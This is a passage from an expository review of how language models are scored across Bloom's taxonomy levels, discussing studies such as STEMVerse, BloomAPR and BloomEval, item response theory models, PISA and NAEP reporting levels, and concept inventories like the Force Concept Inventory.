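| Understand | 0.0% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 92.3% |
| Apply | 63.5% | 31.7% | 26.3% | 26.6% |
| Analyze | 39.5% | 61.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Evaluate | 60.0% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Create | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores don't fall steadily as the levels rise in any subject. In biology, physics and chemistry, all 16 models did better at Analyze than at Apply, while in mathematics all 16 did worse. In biology, every model also did better at Analyze and Evaluate than at Remember. Li and colleagues conclude that models are reliable at recall and other low-level tasks and much worse at higher-level ones. That conclusion fits the mathematics scores fairly well but not the biology scores.

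The most extreme scores probably come from only a few questions. In biology, the scores at Evaluate are all multiples of one eighteenth and those at Create are all 0 or 100%, which suggests that Evaluate has 18 questions and Create has one. Chemistry seems to have 13 questions at Understand. Li and colleagues report a "massive leap" from 60% to 90% at Understand when the Qwen3 model grows from 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In chemistry, that would be four more right answers.

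The gap between Remember and Analyze in biology is more reliable. These levels have about 600 and 900 questions, so a difference of 20 points is far larger than sampling error. But the questions also differ in difficulty. The pool mixes high school exams with graduate-level problems, and a Remember question can ask for something obscure. One asks for the electric and magnetic potentials of a moving charge, a formula from advanced physics courses. The biology scores therefore show that models can fail at hard recall and succeed at easier analysis, but not that a model can analyze a topic without knowing the facts about it.

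Reporting only the knowledge boundary would hide most of this. With τ at 0.6, all 16 models have a boundary of None in biology, physics and chemistry, because none of them scores above 53% at Remember.

Li and colleagues also present individual answers as evidence of a gap between knowledge and reasoning. One is Qwen3-14B's answer to a question about which fundamental force a "pure gauge theory" can never describe. The response printed in the paper gives reasons why gravity is the exception and then selects gravity, but the answer key lists the weak nuclear force. Li and colleagues describe this as correct reasoning followed by an answer that contradicts it, although the selected answer matches the reasoning and contradicts the key.

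### Recall with and without reference material

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used 10,158 multiple-choice questions across the six levels to test knowledge of the Hakka, a minority culture in Taiwan that gets little coverage in training data. Three models answered from memory and then again with a search tool that retrieved passages from a Hakka reference collection.

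| Bloom level | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama-4-Maverick | GPT with search | Gemini with search | Llama with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 68.8% | 76.6% | 69.3% | 93.9% | 96.7% | 92.1% |
| Understand | 84.5% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| Apply | 80.1% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Analyze | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 89.6% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
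| Evaluate | 85.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| Create | 84.8% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.7% |

Every model scored lowest at Remember when it answered from memory and lowest at Create when it could search. Search added 20 to 25 points at Remember but only one to three at Create, so missing facts were apparently not what held the models back at the top level.

The format may explain part of this. Lee and colleagues made the Create tasks multiple-choice, as Abootorabi and colleagues did in BloomBench, and experts chose the most fitting and innovative option in advance. A model with few facts about Hakka art may be able to pick the best-sounding plan for a Hakka art exhibition, but it would probably need more facts to write one.

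Lee and colleagues conclude that models are more accurate at the lower levels, but this is true only with search. They found no significant difference in accuracy between levels across all six columns (p = 0.065). That test combines columns where Remember is the worst level with columns where it is among the best, so much of the difference cancels out.

With τ at 0.8, all three models have a boundary of None when they answer from memory and Create when they can search. Their average accuracy rises by only about ten points, from roughly 81% to 91%. The from-memory boundary would badly mislead someone who plans to give a model reference material, while the from-memory average would mislead them only somewhat.

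### Asking about the same content at every level

Researchers can test the order by writing questions at several levels about the same topic and comparing the answers topic by topic. Suppose a model is asked one Remember question and one Analyze question on each of 600 topics, and correctly answers 90% of the Remember questions and 70% of the Analyze questions. If success at the two levels were unrelated, the model would still pass Analyze on about 42 of the 60 topics where it failed Remember (60 × 0.7). If Analyze required Remember, the model could pass Analyze on those topics only by guessing, and with four options per question it would guess correctly on about 15 (60 × 0.25). A count near 15 would support the order and a count near 42 would be evidence against it, although the two averages would be the same in both cases.

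Cao, Ren and colleagues (2024) automatically built a test of this kind in *StructEval* to catch memorized answers. For each question in an existing benchmark, ChatGPT identified the topic and wrote new questions about it at all six levels, using passages from Wikipedia. When the researchers trained five models on MMLU questions, the models' scores rose by 29 to 40 points on the original test but by less than two points on the new one. These scores combine all the levels, so they don't show whether the models failed in the order of the levels.

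The sample questions also show how hard it is to change only the level. The Apply question about the facial nerve asks what kind of damage weakens both the upper and lower face on one side, and the Analyze question is almost identical. The Evaluate question asks which part of the embryo the nerve develops from, which needs only recall. If a model passed all three or failed all three, that would be little evidence for a hierarchy.

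A question's Bloom level can also be confused with its difficulty. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) examined 378 questions that a language model wrote for data science courses. The model also gave each question a Bloom level and a difficulty rating, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.90. The questions it rated hard were longer and contained more numbers. The study attributes the correlation to the model's labelling habits, since the model produced both labels together. A benchmark built this way would mix up level and difficulty, as Islam and colleagues' question-writing system does.

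*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) is a more recent study with matched content. It uses 2,400 multiple-choice questions, one at each of four levels for each of 600 scenarios. Its statistical model estimates how much performance differs between levels, allowing for some of the underlying practices being harder than others. This can establish that one level is harder on average than another. Testing whether models fail in the order of the levels would also require the topic-by-topic count, which the design would allow.

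### One set of bugs at four levels

In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to software repair. They started with 217 real bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faulty Java programs, and made new versions of each for the next levels. They tested two repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR, which propose a fix, get feedback from tests and try again. They ran each system with six models, including three from 2026 (GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-Coder). The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest results among the 12 combinations of system and model.

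| Bloom level | The task | Bugs with a fix that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Repair the original bug | 54–83% |
| Understand | Repair it after all the names in the code have changed | 22–58% |
| Apply | Repair a similar bug in a small new program | 72–94% |
| Analyze | Repair a bug with the same cause in a real software project | 3–23% |

Scores fall, rise above their starting point and then drop sharply from one level to the next. The first three levels use the same 217 bugs, and no combination fixed more than 125 of the renamed bugs (Understand) or fewer than 157 of the bugs in small programs (Apply). Every combination therefore fixed at least 32 bugs at Apply that it failed to fix at Understand, whereas a strict hierarchy would allow none.

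However, the number depends on lenient tests. Ma and colleagues manually checked a sample of 50 bugs at the Apply level and judged that the 12 combinations had properly repaired only 34% to 56% of them. One fix handled longer commands differently from the correct version but passed because the only test input was "$HOME". They did not report a similar check for the renamed bugs, so it's unclear how many of the inversions would remain under a stricter standard.

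Ma and colleagues don't think that Apply is inherently easier than Remember. They attribute the high scores to the small programs and simple tests. A further experiment supports them. They put bugs with the same underlying causes but a different form into small programs, and the combinations still fixed 72% to 94%. In real projects, they fixed at most 23%. Recognizing a familiar cause in a new form seems to have been easy enough, and working inside a large unfamiliar project was the hard part. (They found suitable projects for only 104 of the bugs, and those may not be typical.)

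The drop at Understand is probably related to memorization. Defects4J is well known, and StarCoder2, the one model with public training data, had trained on the projects in it. GPT-5.4 mini and both Qwen models could rebuild whole functions from fragments without internet access. Familiar names may help a model recall a fix it has seen, and changing them takes away that cue without changing what the program does.

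With τ at 0.6, every combination would fail at Understand, so its boundary would be Remember or None. That boundary is an accurate warning about renamed code, but it leaves out the high scores at Apply and the very low scores at Analyze. The Analyze scores are the most useful result for anyone who wants to repair real software.

### The claim that models stop at Understand

If models don't fail in order, it is risky to infer from a failure at one level that they will also fail at higher levels. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) make this inference in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that language models get no further than Understand, and that this rules out the higher levels because each level relies on the ones below. In their view, models solve problems by extrapolating from training data, and the prompt determines which patterns they extrapolate. The claim covers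 models that only read and write text. It excludes agents and models with tools, which include many of the systems people now use for difficult work.

Bonial and colleagues distinguish fairly strictly between Understand and Apply. A student who can explain what a verb is and recognize familiar verbs is at Understand, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language is at Apply. The revised taxonomy counts carrying out a known procedure as Apply, but they also require the problem to be new, as the 1956 version did.

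In one test, people read short stories and point out social blunders, such as telling a host that you dislike apple pie just before the host serves one. Children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82, and the best models scored 0.4. In other tests, models got worse when researchers changed the rules of a familiar task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9, though they still did better than chance. A model that relied on familiar patterns would behave like this. The effect of renaming in BloomAPR is also consistent with reliance on familiar patterns, although the claim does not cover the repair systems tested there.

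These results are reasonable grounds for doubting that success on a familiar test will carry over to an unfamiliar one. But the tests date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so the results are weak evidence of a limit on what current models can do.

Some of Bonial and colleagues' own examples also seem to belong at the Apply level. After seeing that 1 + 3 gives 5 and 7 + 12 gives 20, a basic version of Llama 3 70B answers 12 for 8 + 3. It had to find the rule, adding one to each sum, and use it on new numbers, much as the linguist does on a larger scale. In another experiment, researchers defined an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", as indulging in frivolity. After a single example, models correctly interpreted new uses of the phrase. Bonial and colleagues count both as extrapolation guided by context. That may well be how the models do it, but knowing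 how they do a task isn't enough to determine its Bloom level.

They acknowledge that their account would be incomplete if a model performed just as well at Apply after changes to the prompt that rule out help from training data. This is a fair test in principle, but in practice it would be hard to prove that nothing in a model's training could have helped.

The argument is weakest in the step from Apply to the higher levels. This step assumes that each level depends on the ones below it, but in STEMVerse all 16 models did better at Analyze than at Apply in three of the four sciences. Bonial and colleagues could reply that the models had memorized answers to the Analyze questions, since memory can look like understanding. STEMVerse uses public questions, so its results can't rule this out.

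### Order in reasoning traces

*BloomEval* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave a Bloom level to each of 94,602 mathematics problems and measured how often models named that level correctly. For 11 of 14 models, the score drops at every step from Remember to Create. DeepSeek-R1's score, for instance, falls from 57% to 38%. The models were therefore worse at labelling higher-level problems, but the scores do not measure how often they solved the problems, so they are not evidence of the steady fall in performance that is missing from other studies.

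The part of the study that bears on order concerns the traces. Duan and colleagues assigned each step of a model's written reasoning to a level and looked for three kinds of irregularity:

- A hierarchy jump skips a level on the way up, for example by going from Understand straight to Analyze.
- A hierarchy break never reaches the level that the problem requires.
- Overthinking brings in knowledge or steps from above the level that the problem requires.

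Breaks occurred in 7% to 16% of correct answers, depending on the model, and in 25% to 44% of wrong ones. This difference would be expected whether or not the levels form a hierarchy, since a model that stops early will often be wrong. Overthinking was also more common in wrong answers (22% to 35%) than in correct ones (6% to 12%), but it doesn't involve missing a lower level. Jumps are a better test of the hierarchy, because if each level required the one below, skipping a level should make a wrong answer more likely. For 12 of the 14 models, however, jumps were more common in correct answers. OpenAI's o1-mini made them in 24.5% of its correct answers and 9.5% of its wrong ones.

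Duan and colleagues regard a jump past lower levels as a flaw even when the answer is right. They cite the 1973 analysis by Madaus, Woods and Nuttall as showing that people must master lower levels first. But that analysis found that the levels branch in a Y shape and that the links between them depended heavily on general ability.

They also tried to make a model, Grok 3, follow the order on 400 higher-level problems. Their detailed prompt included rules for dividing the model's reasoning into ordered steps and a list of verbs for each level. They then removed parts of the prompt.

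| Prompt | Traces with a jump | Traces with a break | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 15.6% | 28.4% | 71.2% |
| Without the rules for ordered steps | 32.3% | 42.5% | 68.5% |
| Without the list of verbs | 35.3% | 45.5% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 45.3% | 49.0% | 55.2% |

The full prompt raised accuracy by 16 points over the ordinary one, but most of that gain seems to come from something other than the order of the steps. Removing the rules for ordered steps doubled the number of jumps but lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. With 400 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so even that small drop could be partly due to chance. Removing the verbs lowered accuracy far more, although it only slightly increased the number of jumps.

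A trace is also an imperfect record of what a model did. The model may carry out a step without writing it down, or write down a step that had no effect on its answer. When a trace goes from Understand to Analyze, the model may have skipped Apply or done it without writing it down.

### Levels in internal activations

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) avoids relying on what a model writes. It uses the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a question. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from these numbers, in this case the question's Bloom level. If h is the list of activations, the probe gives each level k a score

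s_k = w_k · h + b_k

and predicts the level with the highest score. Training sets the weights w_k and the constant b_k for each level.

The probes identified the level about 90% of the time. Questions at different levels tend to use different verbs, so a probe might rely on words like "define" and "design", but classifiers trained only on surface features of the text did substantially worse. Question length did not differ significantly between levels, though the result was close to the usual cutoff (p = 0.053, against 0.05). The models therefore seem to represent something about the type of question beyond its wording.

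These results don't measure how well a model answers the questions. A model may represent a question as asking for an evaluation and still evaluate badly. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the levels form a sequence. The probe has separate weights for each level, so it could do just as well with six unordered categories, such as school subjects. To find out whether higher levels depend on lower ones inside a model, researchers could disable whatever the model uses to recall a set of facts and test whether it can still answer analysis questions about them.

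## What item response theory says about totals and levels

The knowledge boundary and the average each reduce a list of passes and failures to one number. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for educational tests, helps show how much information each one loses. The models estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same set of answers. The simplest case leaves out chance.

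### Seven patterns out of 64

On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes every easier one. Passing or failing each of the six Bloom levels gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and only seven fit the scale. They run from no levels passed, through Remember alone, up to all six. In those seven, the boundary can be worked out from the number of levels passed, and vice versa. Someone who passed four levels must have passed the first four, so their boundary is Analyze.

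Outside those seven patterns, the boundary discards information.

| Knowledge boundary | Patterns that receive it | Levels passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 to 5 |
| Remember | 16 | 1 to 5 |
| Understand | 8 | 2 to 5 |
| Apply | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Analyze | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Evaluate | 1 | 5 |
| Create | 1 | 6 |

Half of the patterns receive None because they include a failure at Remember. The number of levels passed also loses information, since twenty patterns have three passes and the number 3 doesn't show which levels were passed.

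BASKET's results fit a Guttman scale in 21 of the 27 combinations of setting and threshold. In 11 of those 21, the model passed every level, which would fit any order and so is not evidence for this one. In the six combinations that don't fit, the boundary can leave out levels the model passed. For example, with τ at 0.8, GPT-4o-Mini at the higher temperature passes five levels and Llama passes only Understand, but both have a boundary of None.

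### The Rasch model

Real test-takers sometimes slip on easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that allows for this. It gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's latent ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% when ability is one unit below.

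Suppose a test has one task at each Bloom level, with difficulties rising evenly, and a test-taker has an ability of 1.

| Task | Difficulty b | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | −2 | 95% |
| Understand | −1 | 88% |
| Apply | 0 | 73% |
| Analyze | 1 | 50% |
| Evaluate | 2 | 27% |
| Create | 3 | 12% |

The probabilities fall steadily, but this person's answers will fit a Guttman scale only 56% of the time. The other 44% of the time, the person will fail a task and pass a harder one by chance. Failing a single task and passing a single harder one is therefore weak evidence against an order of difficulty. Chance matters much less when each level has hundreds of items, as Remember and Analyze do in STEMVerse's biology questions.

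### Why the total is enough

Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers is sufficient for ability, provided everyone takes the same items. This means that once we know how many items a test taker got right, knowing which ones they got right adds nothing about their ability.

To see why, write xᵢ = 1 for a right answer to item i and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the number of right answers. If the answers are independent for a given ability, the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the separate probabilities:

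P(pattern) = exp(rθ − Σxᵢbᵢ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − bᵢ))

Two patterns with the same r have the same denominator and the same term exp(rθ), so both cancel in the ratio of the patterns' probabilities. Which pattern is more likely therefore depends only on the item difficulties, not on ability.

In the example, when a person gets five answers right, the probability that the missed task is Create is 63%, and the probability that it is Remember is 0.4%. These probabilities are the same for weak and strong test-takers, so both patterns give the same estimate of ability, about 2.9. The boundary, however, is Evaluate if the person missed Create and None if they missed Remember, a large difference that is unrelated to ability.

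So if the Rasch model holds, the boundary can't add any information about ability to the total. It usually contains less, because it leaves out every answer after the first failure. Fisher information measures how much an item contributes, and in the Rasch model it equals P(1 − P). For the test-taker with an ability of 1, the six tasks together provide 0.90 units, and the boundary keeps only 0.53, or 59%.

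The pattern can still help check the model. Missing only the easiest task should happen to about one in 230 people with five right answers. If it happens often, the answer key may be wrong, or a single ability may not describe these test-takers.

### Items that deserve different weights

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a:

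P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item's discrimination, a, is large, the probability of a right answer rises steeply as ability passes the item's difficulty, but if a is near zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well. The table uses the same six difficulties as before, with invented discriminations.

| Task | b | a | Probability at θ = 1 | Probability at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
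| Remember | −2 | 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| Understand | −1 | 2 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Apply | 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| Analyze | 1 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Evaluate | 2 | 2 | 12% | 98% |
| Create | 3 | 0.5 | 27% | 62% |

The weaker test-taker does better at Create than at Evaluate, but the stronger one does much better at Evaluate, so no single sequence of levels fits both. In the Rasch model, by contrast, the order of difficulty is the same for everyone.

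The plain total is no longer sufficient either. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show that the estimate of ability satisfies

Σaᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

The estimate therefore depends on the answers only through Σaᵢxᵢ, a total that weights each right answer by its item's discrimination. If all the discriminations are equal, the estimate depends only on the number of right answers.

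*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates. In the example, two models each get three answers right. The one that gets Remember, Apply and Create right has a weighted total of 2 and an estimated ability of about −1.1. The one that gets Remember, Understand and Evaluate right has a weighted total of 5 and an estimated ability of about 1.8. Once the weighted total is known, the boundary still adds no information about ability, since it uses neither the weights nor the later answers.

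Takayama and Shimizu found this effect in real data. On high school government questions from MMLU, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when Takayama and Shimizu weighted the average by discrimination. They caution that most of this merging follows from the equation for ability, so it doesn't show that the families are alike.

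### When models take different items

Totals are also not comparable when test-takers face different items. Suppose one model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions with difficulty 0, and another correctly answers 50% of a set with difficulty 2. Under the Rasch model, the first has an ability of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2) and the second an ability of 2, so average accuracy ranks the less able model higher.

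*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues that simple averages fail in this way when results are sparse and items differ widely in difficulty. Its experiments outside language use synthetic data generated from the two-parameter model, so they show how much error averaging introduces if that model is right, but not whether real results follow it.

The correction also requires the tests to share some items or test-takers. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from hard questions or a weak group. BASKET avoids this problem because all its models answer the same items, which is the case where a total works best.

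### What a level can add

An ability of 1.39 means little to most people. A level can add meaning by linking a position on the scale to what people there can do. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, does this for its scores.

The OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* explains that PISA students take different but overlapping sets of questions, and that a model using each question's difficulty and discrimination places students and questions on one scale. When the OECD first established the scale for each subject, it set the average across its member countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. After building the scale, it uses cut scores to divide it into levels and describes the tasks that students at each level can mostly do. The figures here are for science and come from the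 OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

| Levels | Lowest score for each level | What students can typically do | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b, 1a | 261, 335 | Recognize a simple explanation in a familiar situation | 24.6% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 410, 484, 559 | Explain everyday phenomena, read data and judge simple claims | 67.1% |
| 5, 6 | 633, 708 | Combine complex information and critique methods and evidence | 7.2% |

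Level 2 is the baseline, which the OECD describes as the point where students move from knowing some science to using it. That description is more informative than a score of 410. But the cut scores are evenly spaced, about 75 points apart, so they don't mark natural breaks in ability. Slovenia's average of 484 and France's of 483 fall on either side of the cut for Level 3, although the difference is not statistically significant.

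Unlike Bloom levels, PISA levels sort questions by measured difficulty, whatever kind of thinking they require. Students at Level 2 can evaluate a simple design for an experiment, and students at the top two levels can evaluate several alternative designs. Both tasks would count as Evaluate in the revised taxonomy. Because PISA levels are ranges on one scale, anyone who reaches Level 4 is also above Level 3. Bloom levels don't guarantee this order, so the knowledge boundary depends on finding it in the results.

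Testers could check whether Bloom levels fall in order of measured difficulty. *Cumulative Ordering as Evidence of Construct Validity for Assessments of Developmental Attributes* (2024) describes a method in which researchers use a theory of how knowledge builds up to predict the order of the tasks' Rasch difficulties, then check the prediction. For Bloom's taxonomy, Analyze items would have to be mostly harder than Apply items. Even if they were, this would establish only an order of difficulty, because a harder task need not depend on an easier one.

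The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American students, reports three levels called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. To illustrate them, NAEP publishes item maps, which place short descriptions of questions along the score scale. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets the cut scores, warns that the maps need interpretation, because a question may be hard due to an unusually tempting wrong option, and its difficulty may conflict with experts' judgment of the thinking it demands. Subject experts therefore use the maps as one source among several when they describe the levels.

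The OECD reports both the average score and the share of students at each level, because two countries can have the same average when one has many excellent students and the other has few very weak ones.

### How likely success has to be

A tester has to choose how likely success must be before saying that someone "can do" a task. This likelihood is called the response probability. NAEP's *Item Mapping Procedures* explains that NAEP needed such a convention to place items on its scale. PISA defines an item's difficulty by a 50% chance of success, but often uses 62% when it describes what students have mastered.

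In the Rasch model, the hardest item that a person answers correctly with probability p has difficulty

b = θ − ln(p/(1 − p))

If mastery requires a 50% chance of success, the logarithm is zero, so a person masters items up to their own ability. If it requires an 80% chance, the logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39, so they master only items at least 1.39 units below their ability. For the test-taker with an ability of 1, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% lowers the hardest difficulty they can master from 1 to −0.39, which changes how many of the six tasks count as mastered.

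| Response probability | Hardest difficulty mastered | Highest task mastered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | Analyze |
| 62% | 0.51 | Apply |
| 70% | 0.15 | Apply |
| 80% | −0.39 | Understand |

The reliability threshold τ plays much the same role in the knowledge boundary, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower this person's result by two levels without any change in ability. A reader who knows the ability and the item difficulties can recalculate the level for any response probability, but knowing only that a model's boundary is Apply at 0.7 isn't enough to work out the boundary at 0.8.

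### Shorter tests and faulty questions

Researchers have recently applied item response models to language models, usually estimating one ability per benchmark. They do this partly to reduce the cost of testing, since one well-chosen item can replace many uninformative ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then gives a new model one item at a time. After each answer, it updates the ability estimate and picks the unused item with the most information at that ability, a²P(1 − P). The questions therefore soon become easier for weak models and harder for strong ones.

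Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models at 61 to 94 training checkpoints each. They measured the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that target the same ability, and how much its scores varied between neighboring checkpoints, with lower values being better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Score variation, 10 items | Score variation, 500 items |
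|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

On a ten-item test, ranking models by estimated ability instead of accuracy made the ranking considerably better, and choosing the items improved it further. With 500 items, accuracy ranked the models almost as well as Fluid Benchmarking did. The remaining advantage was mainly steadier scores, which came from the choice of items. These results support using item response theory for short or adaptive tests, but they are only weak evidence against using average accuracy on a long test that every model takes.

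Fluid Benchmarking also avoided most questions with a wrong answer key. A set of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a set the method chose. Strong models tend to be marked wrong on such questions, so the questions have low discrimination and the method rarely picks them.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the same clue to look for wrong keys directly. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks and fitted a four-parameter model:

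P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model agrees with the answer key. For each item, Land and Bikel compared the best fit with d = 1 to the best fit with d = 0. They flagged the item if the second fit was better, which meant that stronger models were less likely to agree with the answer key.

Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could analyze. GPT-5.4, another language model, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys, but its errors may overlap with those of the models tested. Land and Bikel's own review found that it sometimes accepted the official answer when the question was ambiguous.

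Wrong answer keys can affect a boundary more than an average because they cluster. Land and Bikel flagged less than 1% of the items in a set of school mathematics problems but 32% in one set of chat comparisons. If every flagged comparison had a wrong key, a perfect model would score 68% on a level made of that set and fail it with τ at 0.7. The model's boundary would stop there, while its average would fall only in proportion to the number of affected items.

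### How far one scale holds

A single ability scale fits some subjects better than others. In November 2026, Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards and fitted a separate scale to each subject. In high school government, a single factor accounted for 63% of the variation between items, and the average discrimination was 1.93. In high school mathematics, the figures were 21% and 0.16, and 121 of the 270 questions had no discrimination. The mathematics total therefore included many questions that didn't separate these models along the fitted scale. Newer models might produce different values.

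The scale also depends on how the tester collects answers. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave the right option, and the other recorded whether its chosen answer was right. For the 22 models on both, the second method tended to produce higher ability estimates. Much of the gap seems to come from the scoring, since a model that gives the right option a probability of 60% gets full credit if only its first choice counts.

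Translation can also change an item's difficulty and discrimination. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to the answers of just over 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the difficulty rankings from two languages had an average correlation of 0.50, while the average for discrimination was only about 0.10. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues compared each item with its English version. Difficulty had shifted significantly for 48.3% of the MGSM items and 31.8% of the items on the second benchmark, Global MMLU.

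On Global MMLU, Dhar and colleagues chose half the items using one language and tested whether they ranked new AI models correctly in another. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 when they chose items by the simpler Rasch model and 0.78 by the two-parameter model. Choosing items by average accuracy also gave 0.88. All the AI models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the largest systems might show a different pattern.

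These shifts matter for putting PISA-style levels on an AI benchmark. A description such as "solves two-step word problems" would be attached to a point on the scale, but the items it is based on may lie at a different point in another language or under another scoring method.

### Too few independent test-takers

School tests can draw on thousands of students for each item, while AI benchmarks usually have few models and many items. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. BASKET has nine settings of only five models, so it couldn't support a trustworthy item response scale.

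Large leaderboards have more entries, but many of the models share a base model or training data, so they make the same mistakes. The usual calculations treat them as independent test-takers, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Land and Bikel left out models so that no pair's answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more, and they still regard the effective number of independent test-takers as below 114. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one model the same question many times doesn't help, because it reduces the noise in that model's answers without adding a test-taker.

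The items also have to be independent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that, once ability is fixed, success on one item should not help predict success on another. Independence can fail even if a model has no memory between questions, and it probably does fail for BASKET's groups of items about a single program.

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) used results from 2,211 models on six benchmarks with up to 12,032 items. A standard program for item response theory failed to reach a solution on four of the six. Their method worked on all six and ran at least 41 times faster than the other methods they tried.

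A scale can't measure models far stronger than those used to build it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every item that none of their 102 models solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would soon reach those items, but the scale couldn't rank them by difficulty until researchers refitted it with results from newer models.

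## What concept inventories learn from wrong answers

The item response models described so far treat all wrong answers to a question alike. Teachers often need to distinguish between them, because a student who holds a mistaken belief needs different help from one who guessed. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options each match a known misconception, so the wrong option a student chooses is a clue to what the student believes.

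The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, which the physics educators David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has 30 questions about force and motion, each with five options and none requiring mathematics. According to *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025), its success led researchers to write many similar tests for other topics in physics.

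### From interviews to wrong options

*Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (Kieser, Wulff and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build a concept inventory. Researchers ask experts, often 15 to 20, to agree on the topics. The researchers then interview and observe students to find out how they think about those topics, and probe further with open-ended questions. The common mistakes become the wrong options of a multiple-choice test. Researchers interview students again to check that they understand the questions and choose each option for the expected reason. Finally, whole classes take the test, ideally a few hundred students or more, and the researchers check its reliability.

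Most people grow up thinking of force as something an active object does to a passive one. Test writers can check whether a student still thinks this way by asking which of two unequal objects pushes harder on the other when they collide. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal. One wrong option is that the larger object pushes harder, and another is that the faster one does. A student who believes either of these could still pass an ordinary physics exam by memorizing formulas.

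Hestenes and his colleagues recommended their test for identifying misconceptions and evaluating teaching. But *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) notes that the group saw only "limited value" in using it to place students in courses, the kind of decision a single level is supposed to help with.

### Same scores, different misconceptions

Suppose two AI models take a mechanics test with ten questions at each Bloom level, and both miss the same two questions at every level. Each missed question involves a small moving cart that hits a large cart at rest. Model A answers as if heavier objects always push harder, and Model B answers as if faster objects always do.

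Both models average 80%, have identical level profiles, and have a knowledge boundary of Create when τ is 0.8. Any ability estimate based only on whether answers are right or wrong is also the same for both. But the wrong options they choose suggest how each will answer new questions.

| Collision | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small moving cart hits a large cart at rest (on the test) | The large cart pushes harder (wrong) | The small cart pushes harder (wrong) |
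| Moving cart hits an equal cart at rest (new) | The forces are equal (right) | The moving cart pushes harder (wrong) |
| Large and small carts meet at the same speed (new) | The large cart pushes harder (wrong) | The forces are equal (right) |

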